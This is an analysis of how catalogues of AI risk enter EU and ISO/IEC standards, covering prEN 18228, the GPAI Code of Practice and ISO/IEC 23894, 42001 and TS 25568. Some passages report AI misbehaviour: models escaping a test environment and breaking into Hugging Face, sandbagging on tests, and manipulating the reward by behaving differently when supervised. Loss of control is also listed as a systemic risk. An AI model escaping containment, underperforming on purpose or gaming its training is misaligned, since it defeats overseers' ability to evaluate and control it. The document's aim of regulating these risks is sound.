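A committee that has the right to copy a list of risks still has to get it through several rounds of drafting, voting and review. For the AI Act's high-risk systems, the natural place for such a list is prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. The people who proposed it wanted it to include a whole catalogue, but the May 2026 draft has a five-page annex of examples instead.

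### Six stages, and who can change a list at each

Pouget and colleagues divide the making of a harmonised standard into six stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do to a list of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The European Commission, after consulting the standards organisations and others | Ask for a list, or leave the matter open |
| 2. Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Add, rewrite or delete entries, or drop the list |
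| 3. Enquiry | National standards bodies vote and comment, and the experts respond | Propose changes, which the experts may accept or reject |
| 4. Formal vote | National standards bodies | Accept or reject the whole standard, with minor edits at most |
| 5. Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Print what the national bodies approved |
| 6. Assessment and citation | The Commission | Refuse to cite the standard, but not rewrite the list |

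The idea of including checklists seems to have come from the people who proposed the risk standard, not from the European Commission. Their proposal, which BSI put online for comment, presented the checklists as a way to "further implement" the Commission's request. The Commission amended that request in 2025 to set a later deadline, but did not change the scope or technical content of the standards.

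A list is easiest to add or remove during drafting. The experts in a working group must agree unanimously or, if they can't, reach a consensus before a draft moves on. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. Decisions about any list therefore stayed with the European experts.

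Suppose an expert from a consumer group wants the standard to mention that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. During drafting, she can submit a paragraph and argue for it in meetings. If the editor rejects it, she can ask the group to reconsider. According to ETUC, the group was working through more than 400 such requests on the risk standard in late 2025.

At the enquiry stage, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, even without belonging to it. The consumer group is probably less likely to get a change accepted by then, because the draft is complete and countries often ask for opposite changes. The experts can look for a compromise, or they can reject a comment and risk losing that country's vote later. They can also drop controversial material. A long list of risks may be especially likely to be dropped, since every entry gives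 somebody a reason to object and the standard can work without the list.

The Commission can influence a standard well before it assesses the finished version. Before the enquiry, it checks each AI standard it has requested, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission says that it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. It also says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and covers the Act's requirements. The Commission could therefore object to a list that misstates the Act, but it could not add a risk of its own. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

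### What the draft risk standard contains

The risk identification clause in the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 has four parts, according to the table of contents on iTeh Standards. They cover the system's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable misuse, its characteristics related to risk, and the hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.

For the tool that summarises job applications, the intended purpose is whatever the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft's definition, misuse can be deliberate or can result from interaction with other AI systems. The provider would therefore have to consider a recruiter's AI assistant sending the tool questions it was not built to answer. The provider would also list the fine-tuning on old summaries among the tool's characteristics, and then identify hazards from the intended purpose,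 the possible misuse and these characteristics.

Providers also have to consider which people are especially vulnerable. Under the draft, this includes everyone under 18 and can include people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, which would cover many job applicants.

This method starts from one product, so it can find hazards that no general catalogue would include. But it depends on what the provider's staff can think of. If none of them has heard that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, they may record the fine-tuning as a characteristic of the product and see no danger in it. They could learn of the danger from a list of known hazards.

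The draft's own list is Annex A, "Examples of hazards and related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms", which fills pages 53 to 57. If each example takes about 100 words and a page holds about 400, the annex has room for roughly 20 examples. The AI Standards Lab catalogue has 109 risk sources, and each would be longer in this format. Annex A can therefore show providers what a well-described hazard looks like, but it is too short to serve as a checklist.

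Some of the catalogue would not belong in the draft, which is for providers of AI systems rather than developers of general-purpose models, who have no European standard yet. For example, entries about evaluating a model before release would be of limited use to a small company that buys access to someone else's model. The draft also has a clause on collecting and reviewing information after a product goes on sale, which may reveal hazards that nobody listed in advance.

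### An informative annex compared with a requirement

Annex A is informative, so a provider can comply with the standard without using it. That would change if the same examples were part of a requirement, such as "the provider shall assess each of the following hazards and record the result" (an invented wording). An auditor could then check the provider's records for each listed hazard. A provider that had skipped the one on fine-tuning would not comply with the clause, and so could not rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

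Even so, an informative list can matter in a dispute. The AI Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks regardless of what the annex contains, and both the Act and the draft refer to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider who overlooked a hazard listed in the annex would find it hard to argue that no competent developer could have known about it.

There are good reasons not to make a long list compulsory. Many entries would be irrelevant to any given product, and a provider might not look for hazards beyond the list. Some entries go out of date with each generation of models, and changing them would mean revising the standard, which is slow. Under the checklist the Commission uses to assess standards, a standard should also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. An entry about users who trust a chatbot too much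 would be hard to turn into a requirement that meets these criteria, because two auditors could easily disagree about whether a provider had considered it enough.

A committee could also require providers to consult a current list of hazards and record which entries apply, without putting the list itself in the standard. Auditors could then check these records, and others could keep the list up to date. This seems a better fit for AI than either five pages of optional examples or a hundred compulsory entries.

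### The catalogue project and the AI Standards Lab

The larger list may still be developed. ETUC reported in December 2025 that JTC 21's Working Group 2, which writes the risk standard, would start a "Risk Catalogue project" in 2026. The project would build on earlier contributions that the group had set aside to finish the standard faster.

By July 2026 the committee was developing a technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. This is presumably the project originally proposed, since its title closely resembles the name of the checklists in the proposal. The report had no document number yet, so it probably won't be published soon.

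A technical report contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity, so providers will have even less reason to read it than an annex to a standard they already own. However, it has room for hundreds of entries, and the committee can update it without revising the risk standard.

There seems to be no public evidence that JTC 21 has used text from the AI Standards Lab catalogue. The newsletter, the data sheet and the original proposal do not mention the Lab. The public evidence of a connection is circumstantial. The Lab set out to write for this committee, and Koen Holtman took part in its work. DIN dates the start of the project on the risk standard to 9 April 2024, soon after the Lab advertised for analysts. The contributions that the group set aside may well have included some of the Lab's.

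The lack of a named source is weak evidence that the committee did not use the catalogue, because working drafts are confidential and CC0 does not require users to credit the catalogue. Anyone who buys the full draft of prEN 18228 could compare Annex A with the catalogue. A shared sentence would be strong evidence of copying, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence against it, since a drafter would have had to rewrite each entry to fit the steps from hazard to harm.

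If the Lab's text was among the contributions, its experience also shows that a committee short of time can drop text that has the right vocabulary and licence.

### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

JTC 21 missed the Commission's first deadline of 30 April 2025. Slides published by the Council of the European Union give August 2026 as the new deadline. In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

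CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if a draft did well enough at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

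Skipping the vote saves months, but it makes a list of hazards harder to correct. Suppose CEN and CENELEC skip the vote on prEN 18228, and a national body points out that Annex A omits an important hazard. They could publish the standard without adding that hazard, even if every expert agreed with the comment.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, could not use the shortcut. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national bodies could vote and comment on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The draft failed. ETUC reported that too few countries voted in favour, that they represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft attracted 1,288 comments. The experts revised it, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote closed on 11 June.

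CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the publication of its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard therefore now gives the presumption of conformity, but it offers little help with finding risks. The October 2025 draft had annexes on consulting interested parties and on the standard's relationship to other standards, but none that listed hazards.

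The risk standard is further behind. The experts finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission to check. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and national bodies collected comments at different times. The Greek body, ELOT, took them until 30 June, and the Finnish period ended on 9 July (SFS, *Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026). The German body, DIN, published the draft in German and English, then took comments from 11 September to 11 November. If the enquiry lasted twelve weeks, like the one on EN 18286, the European vote closed at the end of July, too early to take account of the German comments.

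No result of the enquiry appears to be public as of early December. In June, iTeh Standards gave 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date, well after CEN and CENELEC's own target.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

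The extra time may not be enough for the first group of providers. EN 18286 was cited about three months after it was adopted. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk standard at the end of March 2027 and the Commission is equally quick, it will be cited around the end of June. A company with a hiring tool would then have about five months to apply the standard. Pouget and colleagues thought providers should ideally have the standards a year before the duties begin.

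### Who takes part in the drafting

Critics say the system works behind closed doors and that large technology companies dominate it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who sent the Commission detailed questions in September 2025. The organisation wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wants consultants to name the clients they represent.

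The Commission replied that it does not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants also must not reveal who said what in meetings without consent. The Commission argued that the 2024 judgment on free access to harmonised standards does not apply to the drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone may comment during the enquiry.

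The legal argument is plausible, but the enquiry is a poor substitute for open drafting. By then the experts have made the main choices, and under the October 2025 measures they may defer comments to the next version. The decision to set aside the risk catalogue, for example, changed how much practical help the standard gives providers, and the public learned about it from one sentence in a newsletter. The European Ombudsman evidently still saw a problem in November 2026, when she asked the Commission for more transparency.

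The Commission considers it reasonable for companies to play a central part in writing the standards, because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users. It also cites a survey of JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. However, only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC, whose newsletter reported the survey, warned that the respondents might not be representative. If everyone who did not answer worked in industry, the other groups' share could be as low as 38%. A count of people also does not show how many hours each could spend on drafting, or whether an "independent" consultant has corporate clients.

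CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. They point to its task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads, and say the process remains open despite the small drafting group because the working groups still see each draft. Their reply has some merit. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small firms. SBS, an organisation for small businesses, chairs the working group responsible for the risk standard. But drawing the drafting group from people who were already active favours organisations that could afford to take part.

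Money is a serious obstacle for the others. National committees typically charge a membership fee, and the volunteer experts get no travel expenses by default. The comments on EN 18286 alone led to a five-day meeting in London. The Joint Research Centre points out that the Commission's request calls for measures to help small firms and societal groups take part. The EU funds four such organisations. On average it gives ETUC €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, but these grants cover their work on standards of every kind.

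### Whether a public catalogue helps smaller groups

Ready-made text can save a small organisation some work. The consumer group's expert could take the catalogue entry on fine-tuning, add an example about job applicants and submit it within an hour or two. Without the catalogue, she would first have to read the research and learn the committee's style. The entry would also show other experts that others share her concern.

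But writing is only a small part of participating. She would still have to attend the meetings where the experts discuss her paragraph and defend it against people whose employers pay for their time. Companies can also use the catalogue for free, including to prepare objections to entries that would be expensive for them.

The catalogue may be more valuable to groups that have no expert in the committee. During an enquiry, a charity for disabled people could compare Annex A with the catalogue and ask its national body to request that any missing hazards be added. The charity would need the draft, which costs at least €173.40 from DIN in the German-English edition. It would also need to find out about the enquiry in time to comment. The Greek comment period on the risk standard lasted less than eight weeks.

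## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The standards that the European Commission has requested from JTC 21 are for high-risk AI systems. The company that sells the hiring tool should therefore eventually have a European standard for managing its risks, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside the tool will not. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and their main guide is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July.

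Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. Outsiders could follow the work more easily than JTC 21's because they could read at least the third draft. Signing is voluntary. According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signatories, while Meta refused to sign.

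The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It lists risks, risk sources and measures, so one can read it as a catalogue that also sets duties for these providers.

### Which models and risks are systemic

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to deal with this, for example by updating the threshold.

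Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. Other features, such as harm that happens quickly or is hard to reverse, can also support the classification. Even the most advanced models have many risks that do not meet the three requirements.

The Code lists risks to non-discrimination among its examples of risks to consider. But a much weaker model could make the same guess as the hiring tool about an applicant's maternity leave, so the developer could reasonably conclude that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Anyone who used the Code as a general catalogue would miss many ordinary risks for the same reason.

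### What the lists contain

The safety chapter starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, harm to animals and the concentration of power.

Four risks have a special status as *specified systemic risks*:

- A model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or make such an attack much worse.
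- People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- A model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- A model could help someone manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

A separate list contains 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are *capabilities*, or things a model can do, such as automating AI research. Ten are *propensities*, or things it tends to do, such as acting without regard for the law. The other 13 are *affordances* and similar factors in a model's circumstances, such as the tools it can use and its number of users.

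*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Skill at hacking is a capability, a readiness to attack a real company is a propensity, and a route out of the test environment is an affordance. The distinction is useful because a developer could try to reduce any of the three, and each would need different measures.

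The chapter gives eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering the training data, monitoring what a model produces and giving vetted users access first. The security list is more detailed, with 25 objectives and at least one measure for each. To protect unreleased model weights from insiders, for example, a company should check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access to them.

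### What signatories have to do with each list

A company that signs a chapter of the Code commits to all the duties in it, but some of the lists are more binding than others.

| List | Entries | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Specified systemic risks | 4 | Assess every one and define measurable levels of risk for it |
| Types of risk | 5, with examples | Use them to compile a list of other risks, then decide which are systemic |
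| Risk sources | 37 | Consider them when analysing the risks on that list |
| Safety mitigations | 8 | Choose appropriate measures, which need not be among the eight |
| Security mitigations | 25 objectives | Use the listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives |

A signatory that thinks its model is harmless therefore still cannot leave out cyberattacks, but it can decide after analysis that its model poses no systemic risk to the environment. It also cannot treat the lists of sources as complete, because they use the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing a minimum set to which other items may belong.

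### The Code and the AI Standards Lab catalogue

The Code includes many instructions about when to use a measure. The catalogue omits such instructions by design, so it is more informative to compare the risks and measures that the two documents describe.

The catalogue and the Code both cover **flawed evaluations** and mention canary strings, unique markers that help developers keep test questions out of training data. The catalogue has more detail on how tests go wrong, especially through leaked test material, while the Code has more on how to run them. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite searching early. They must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each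 relevant evaluation.

The catalogue covers **fine-tuning** more broadly than the Code. It has an entry on otherwise harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safety training, while the Code's lists mention only deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. The Code adds a duty to make safety mitigations robust against such attempts. A signatory also has to update its report on a model if further training undermines the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This could cover accidental weakening during the developer's own fine-tuning, but the developer may never find out if a customer's fine-tuning has the same effect.

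The two documents categorise **deception** differently. The catalogue has one group of entries on deception and another on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge that it is being tested. The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that notices a test and deliberately does badly. The definition does not mention intent, so it might also cover a model that misleads people because it is itself mistaken. In a crosswalk, "related" would be a safer label than "same". The Code also requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations.

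For **theft of model weights**, the catalogue suggests slow data-centre connections, and the Code suggests limiting the rate of output from interfaces with access to the weights. These measures are similar, but the Code covers much more of basic security, such as multi-factor authentication and software updates, which the catalogue mostly leaves to ISO/IEC standards. Under the Code, a developer can skip the security measures if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable model.

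The documents also define "state of the art" differently. The catalogue and the Commission's request for standards use the term to mean only accepted good practice, while the Code uses it to mean the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. The catalogue labels robustness certificates, which prove that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer, as "Experimental". The Code's examples of safety mitigations include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", without a similar label. A standard for general-purpose models would have to adopt one of the two definitions.

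The similarities do not show that the Code's drafters copied from the catalogue. Gipiškis and colleagues could read the same research as the drafters, who also took international approaches into account when they chose the four specified risks. But the catalogue appeared in October 2024, around the time the drafting began, and Gipiškis and colleagues wrote it for codes of practice as well as standards. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, later wrote a paper with four of the catalogue's authors, and three of them co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025). These personal connections make it likely that some drafters knew of the catalogue, but not that they used its text.

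### Following the Code compared with following a cited standard

Following the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that it would get from following a cited harmonised standard. The Code states in its opening objectives that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. A signatory that has carried out every measure could still have to persuade the AI Office that it has done enough to comply with the Act.

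Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to fulfil the measure on responsibilities if, among other things, it assigns oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or an independent body. This presumption covers only that part of the Code and does not extend to compliance with the Act.

Signing still has advantages. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. The difference began to matter on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received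 additional questions.

### The decision to test the Code first

The Commission decided to see how the Code works before requesting standards for general-purpose models. In November 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission had still not requested the standards by October 2026.

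Even 2030 may now be optimistic. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms that aim to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took the average time, companies would have it in early 2033 at the present pace, or early 2031 at the proposed pace. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their case for conformity, which could help them before the standard is finished.

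The AI Office has been working out with the signatories how to apply the Code. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that the Office set up a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, which it chairs, and that the Code had 29 signatories by then. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Office explained how data on the use of released models can contribute to assessments of systemic risk. Such data could reveal risks missing from the Code's lists.

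Participants in the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these as provisions for a company that might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office insisted that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The AI Standards Lab catalogue has an entry on a similar problem but leaves open what a cautious developer should do.

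The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided further guidance in October. It interprets the Code's three measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture, and includes a detailed checklist for the first. Companies therefore get some of the detail they might expect from a standard, but without the presumption of conformity.

### Whether the Commission should keep waiting

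The main reason to wait before standardising the Code's measures is that nobody yet knows which of them work well enough. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and a standard based on untested practices could keep poor ones in use for years. JTC 21 is also still behind on the standards for high-risk systems. If only 5 to 15 companies have to comply, the AI Office can talk to each of them directly.

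A code should also be easier to revise than a standard. The chairs asked the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Other organisations can build on the chapter between reviews. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has turned much of it into a sample document for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

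However, a standard takes years to develop, which is also a reason to start early. Companies already face enforcement, and much of the Code depends on whether a measure is "appropriate", which the AI Office has to judge case by case. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, but Uuk cites a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that it had only about 40. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Standard tests that others can repeat would make verification easier.

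The Commission could start by standardising the parts of the chapter that change slowly, such as encryption, access controls and the way companies report evaluation results, without waiting for the rest to mature. The lists of dangerous capabilities will probably need revising with each generation of models, so they are better left in the Code for now.

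## ISO and IEC standards on AI risk

Developers of general-purpose models have no European standard to follow yet, but two international standards published in 2023 contain lists they can use. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, wrote both. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI work. SC 42 is now writing a third document, ISO/IEC TS 25568, about the risks of generative AI.

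### The lists in ISO/IEC 23894

Most of ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause, and in many places adds only that the guidance in ISO 31000 applies. The lists are in two informative annexes at the end. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American standards body, the eleven objectives include safety, security, privacy, fairness and robustness. The other six are accountability, transparency and explainability, ease of maintenance, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and having enough good data for training and testing. The seven risk sources are:

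- how complex the system's surroundings are;
- how much the system does without human involvement (its level of automation);
- how hard the system is to understand or explain;
- faults in the hardware;
- problems at particular stages of the system's life cycle;
- how mature the technology is;
- "risk sources related to machine learning".

The two lists belong together because the ISO 31000 tradition treats risk as an effect on objectives. An organisation should begin with an inventory of the AI it develops or uses. For each project, it can then decide which objectives matter and ask how each risk source might affect them. The company that sells the tool for summarising job applications might pair fairness with the level of automation and realise that recruiters could reject people without reading their applications. Pairing every objective with every risk source gives 77 questions. Many will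 reveal no risk, but a team can get through them all in an afternoon.

The entries are very broad, however. The annex on risk sources is three pages long, so each source gets less than half a page on average. "Risk sources related to machine learning" is a single entry, although many of the 109 risk sources in the AI Standards Lab catalogue would fit under it. A team that has never heard of the problem with harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to learn of it from a heading this general. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to keep up with new AI research, which leaves their staff to find specific risks themselves.

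### The controls in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 lists measures, which it calls "controls", and has a stricter procedure for using the list. *ISO 42001 controls*, a guide from the compliance company Konfirmity, describes 38 controls in nine groups: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and relationships with third parties.

An organisation assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs, and then writes a Statement of Applicability. As Mohandas explains in a post for Women in CyberSecurity, it doesn't have to implement all 38 controls, but it must justify each inclusion or exclusion in the statement. For example, an employer that only buys the hiring tool could leave out controls on developing AI because it develops none. A second annex explains how to implement the controls. According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for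 AI?*, organisations may adopt this guidance, modify it or ignore it. A third annex lists possible objectives and risk sources, which ISO/IEC 23894 covers in more detail.

This procedure makes the controls hard to overlook, because an auditor can ask what the organisation decided about each one. But the 38 controls mostly concern how an organisation runs its AI work. The AI Standards Lab catalogue is more helpful for questions such as how to prevent the theft of model weights.

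No new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894 appears to be in preparation. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) mentions new guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 but no revision of either standard. The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 plans to assess within three years whether its existing standards need revising, so the 2023 lists will probably remain in use for some time.

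### The proposal for a list on generative AI

SC 42 circulated the proposal for ISO/IEC TS 25568 on 29 October 2024, and national bodies had until 22 January 2025 to vote. The proposed project leader was Qing An of Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models.

The proposal includes a gap analysis of 16 ISO and IEC documents. In it, ISO/IEC conclude that ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI and does not analyse consequences and likelihood in enough detail. They also find that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for the risks of generative AI, and that no existing ISO standard identifies who should deal with these risks. The new document would refer to other documents for subjects they already cover, such as ISO/IEC 27090 for security threats and ISO/IEC 27091 for privacy.

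The conclusion about risk sources is credible because the seven entries in ISO/IEC 23894 are so broad. But the analysis covers only ISO and IEC documents, although the form also calls for relevant regional and national ones. By then MIT had released its risk repository and NIST had released its profile for generative AI, and the AI Standards Lab catalogue came out the same month. The analysis therefore establishes a gap only in the two organisations' own publications, and the committee might have filled it faster by starting from an outside list.

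The project has moved slowly. It was at the start of the preparatory stage in July 2025, and a ballot on the committee draft began on 8 May 2026, according to the ISO/IEC record on the Serbian standards body's website. ISO's page lists the same stage, and no later one appears to be public. The latest date in the original plan is 20 January 2027, presumably the target for publication. That now looks optimistic, because the committee must first address comments on its draft. The result will be a technical specification that gives guidance, so companies will not have to follow it. A joint group on health is investigating whether the document needs requirements specific to healthcare.

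### Objectives and risk sources in the 2024 outline

The proposal came with an outline of the document. The outline shows what the proposers had in mind in 2024, and the draft that went to ballot in 2026 may be very different. It has eight objectives, each compared with the same objective for conventional AI:

| Objective | Compared with conventional AI |
|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Refined |
| No catastrophic threat from generated knowledge | New |
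| No incitement, deception or instigation on the scale of a society | Same, with a bigger impact |
| Accuracy of generated content | New |
| Privacy and copyright | Refined |
| Transparency, explainability and accountability | Same, with a bigger impact |
| Fairness | Same, with a bigger impact |
| Security and resilience | Refined |

An international committee will find it hard to agree on some of the detail. The accuracy objective requires generated content to align with "mainstream social values", and the fairness objective requires it to align with "various preferences in society". A chatbot answering a question about religion or abortion may be unable to do both, and mainstream values differ from country to country.

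The outline also seems to take some of its wording from outside ISO and IEC. It uses the phrase "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", which is the name of a category in NIST's profile for generative AI, but its bibliography lists only ISO and IEC documents. A reader who found the phrase in both documents might mistake it for independent agreement.

The outline then lists 21 risk sources, arranged by stage of an AI system's life, from inception to retirement. It marks two as new and ten as refined, aggravated or both. The other nine are the same as in conventional AI.

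"Training data management" is a risk source at the design and development stage, and the outline marks it as both refined and aggravated. The refinement is that training data may include copyrighted works that the developer has no permission to use, which ISO/IEC consider not typical of conventional AI. Private information in the data aggravates the risk because a generative system can leak it and also fabricate images of the people concerned.

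"Reinforcement learning with human feedback", at the same stage, is one of the two new risk sources. People judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers those people prefer. The model may learn to manipulate the reward, for example by behaving differently when people are supervising it. The label "new" is debatable, since researchers used the technique to train game-playing programs years before ChatGPT.

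The claim that nine risk sources are unchanged deserves more suspicion. Two of them, "testing data" and "testing implementation", are described only as the same as before, yet the AI Standards Lab catalogue has 26 risk sources in its chapter on evaluations. Leaked test questions, for instance, are a much bigger problem for a model trained on a large part of the web than for one trained on a hospital's own scans.

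### Who is responsible for each risk

A second table in the outline assigns parties to the risk sources, but mostly by stage. It assigns both examples above to data providers, developers of foundation models, and developers of fine-tuned models. The company that sells the hiring tool is in the last group, and could not tell from the table whether it or the original developer should check the training data for unlicensed works.

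The outline is also unclear about what the assignment means. The clause refers to parties "responsible for risk addressing", while the table's title refers to those "facing the risks". These may be different parties. For example, a job applicant faces the risk of an unfair summary but cannot address it.

ISO/IEC sensibly hold that parties should not be responsible for risks at stages they cannot control. Their example is malicious users, who are hard to manage through the model itself and easier for platforms and service providers to deal with. This principle would suit companies that develop models, but Alibaba also sells cloud services, so it could gain responsibilities as well as lose them. For malicious use, the table names AI providers and regulators, although a voluntary document cannot oblige a regulator to act.

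### What the committee could take from a longer list

The AI Standards Lab catalogue divides "training data management" much more finely. It has separate entries on the difficulty of filtering huge collections of web pages, poor documentation of data that passes between organisations, changes to data by people who lack expertise in its subject, and weak quality control during collection. Each problem needs a different response. Better filters do not supply missing documentation, for example, and the team that collects the data may not be the one that alters it. With a single row for the whole subject, a company could check only its copyright licences and conclude that it had managed its training data adequately.

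The catalogue could also supply rows that the outline lacks. The outline presents fine-tuning as a way of teaching a model to recognise harmful inputs, but has no row for the risk that harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. The committee could copy the catalogue's entry on this risk, place it under design and development, mark it as refined or new, and assign it to developers of fine-tuned models.

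The catalogue's measures might be even more useful to the committee than its risk sources, because they could help to fill the clauses on risk analysis, treatment and controls. Those clauses are only headings in the outline, although the lack of controls was one of the reasons for the project.

The committee would have to leave out much of the catalogue, though. Following its own plan, it would send most entries on attacks and cybersecurity to ISO/IEC 27090. Those two chapters contain 16 of the catalogue's risk sources, and without them 93 would remain, more than four times as many as in the outline. Some of these have little to do with generative AI, such as the entry on stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. The committee would probably also have to drop the 15 measures labelled "Experimental", or at least keep their label. It would then need to check every description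 written for the models of 2024.

The remaining entries would need new information as well as cuts. The catalogue does not cover how each risk compares with those of conventional AI, who should address it, or which of the eight objectives it affects. Experts would have to agree on all three for every entry, which is a good reason to choose thirty or forty entries instead of ninety.

### How international standards become European ones

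Under the scope published in CEN and CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the European committee JTC 21 must consider adopting relevant standards from SC 42, as well as writing documents that support EU law. According to The European Files, a policy magazine, adoption minimises the differences between European and international standards. Each difference can mean a second set of procedures and records for companies that sell the same product in Europe and elsewhere.

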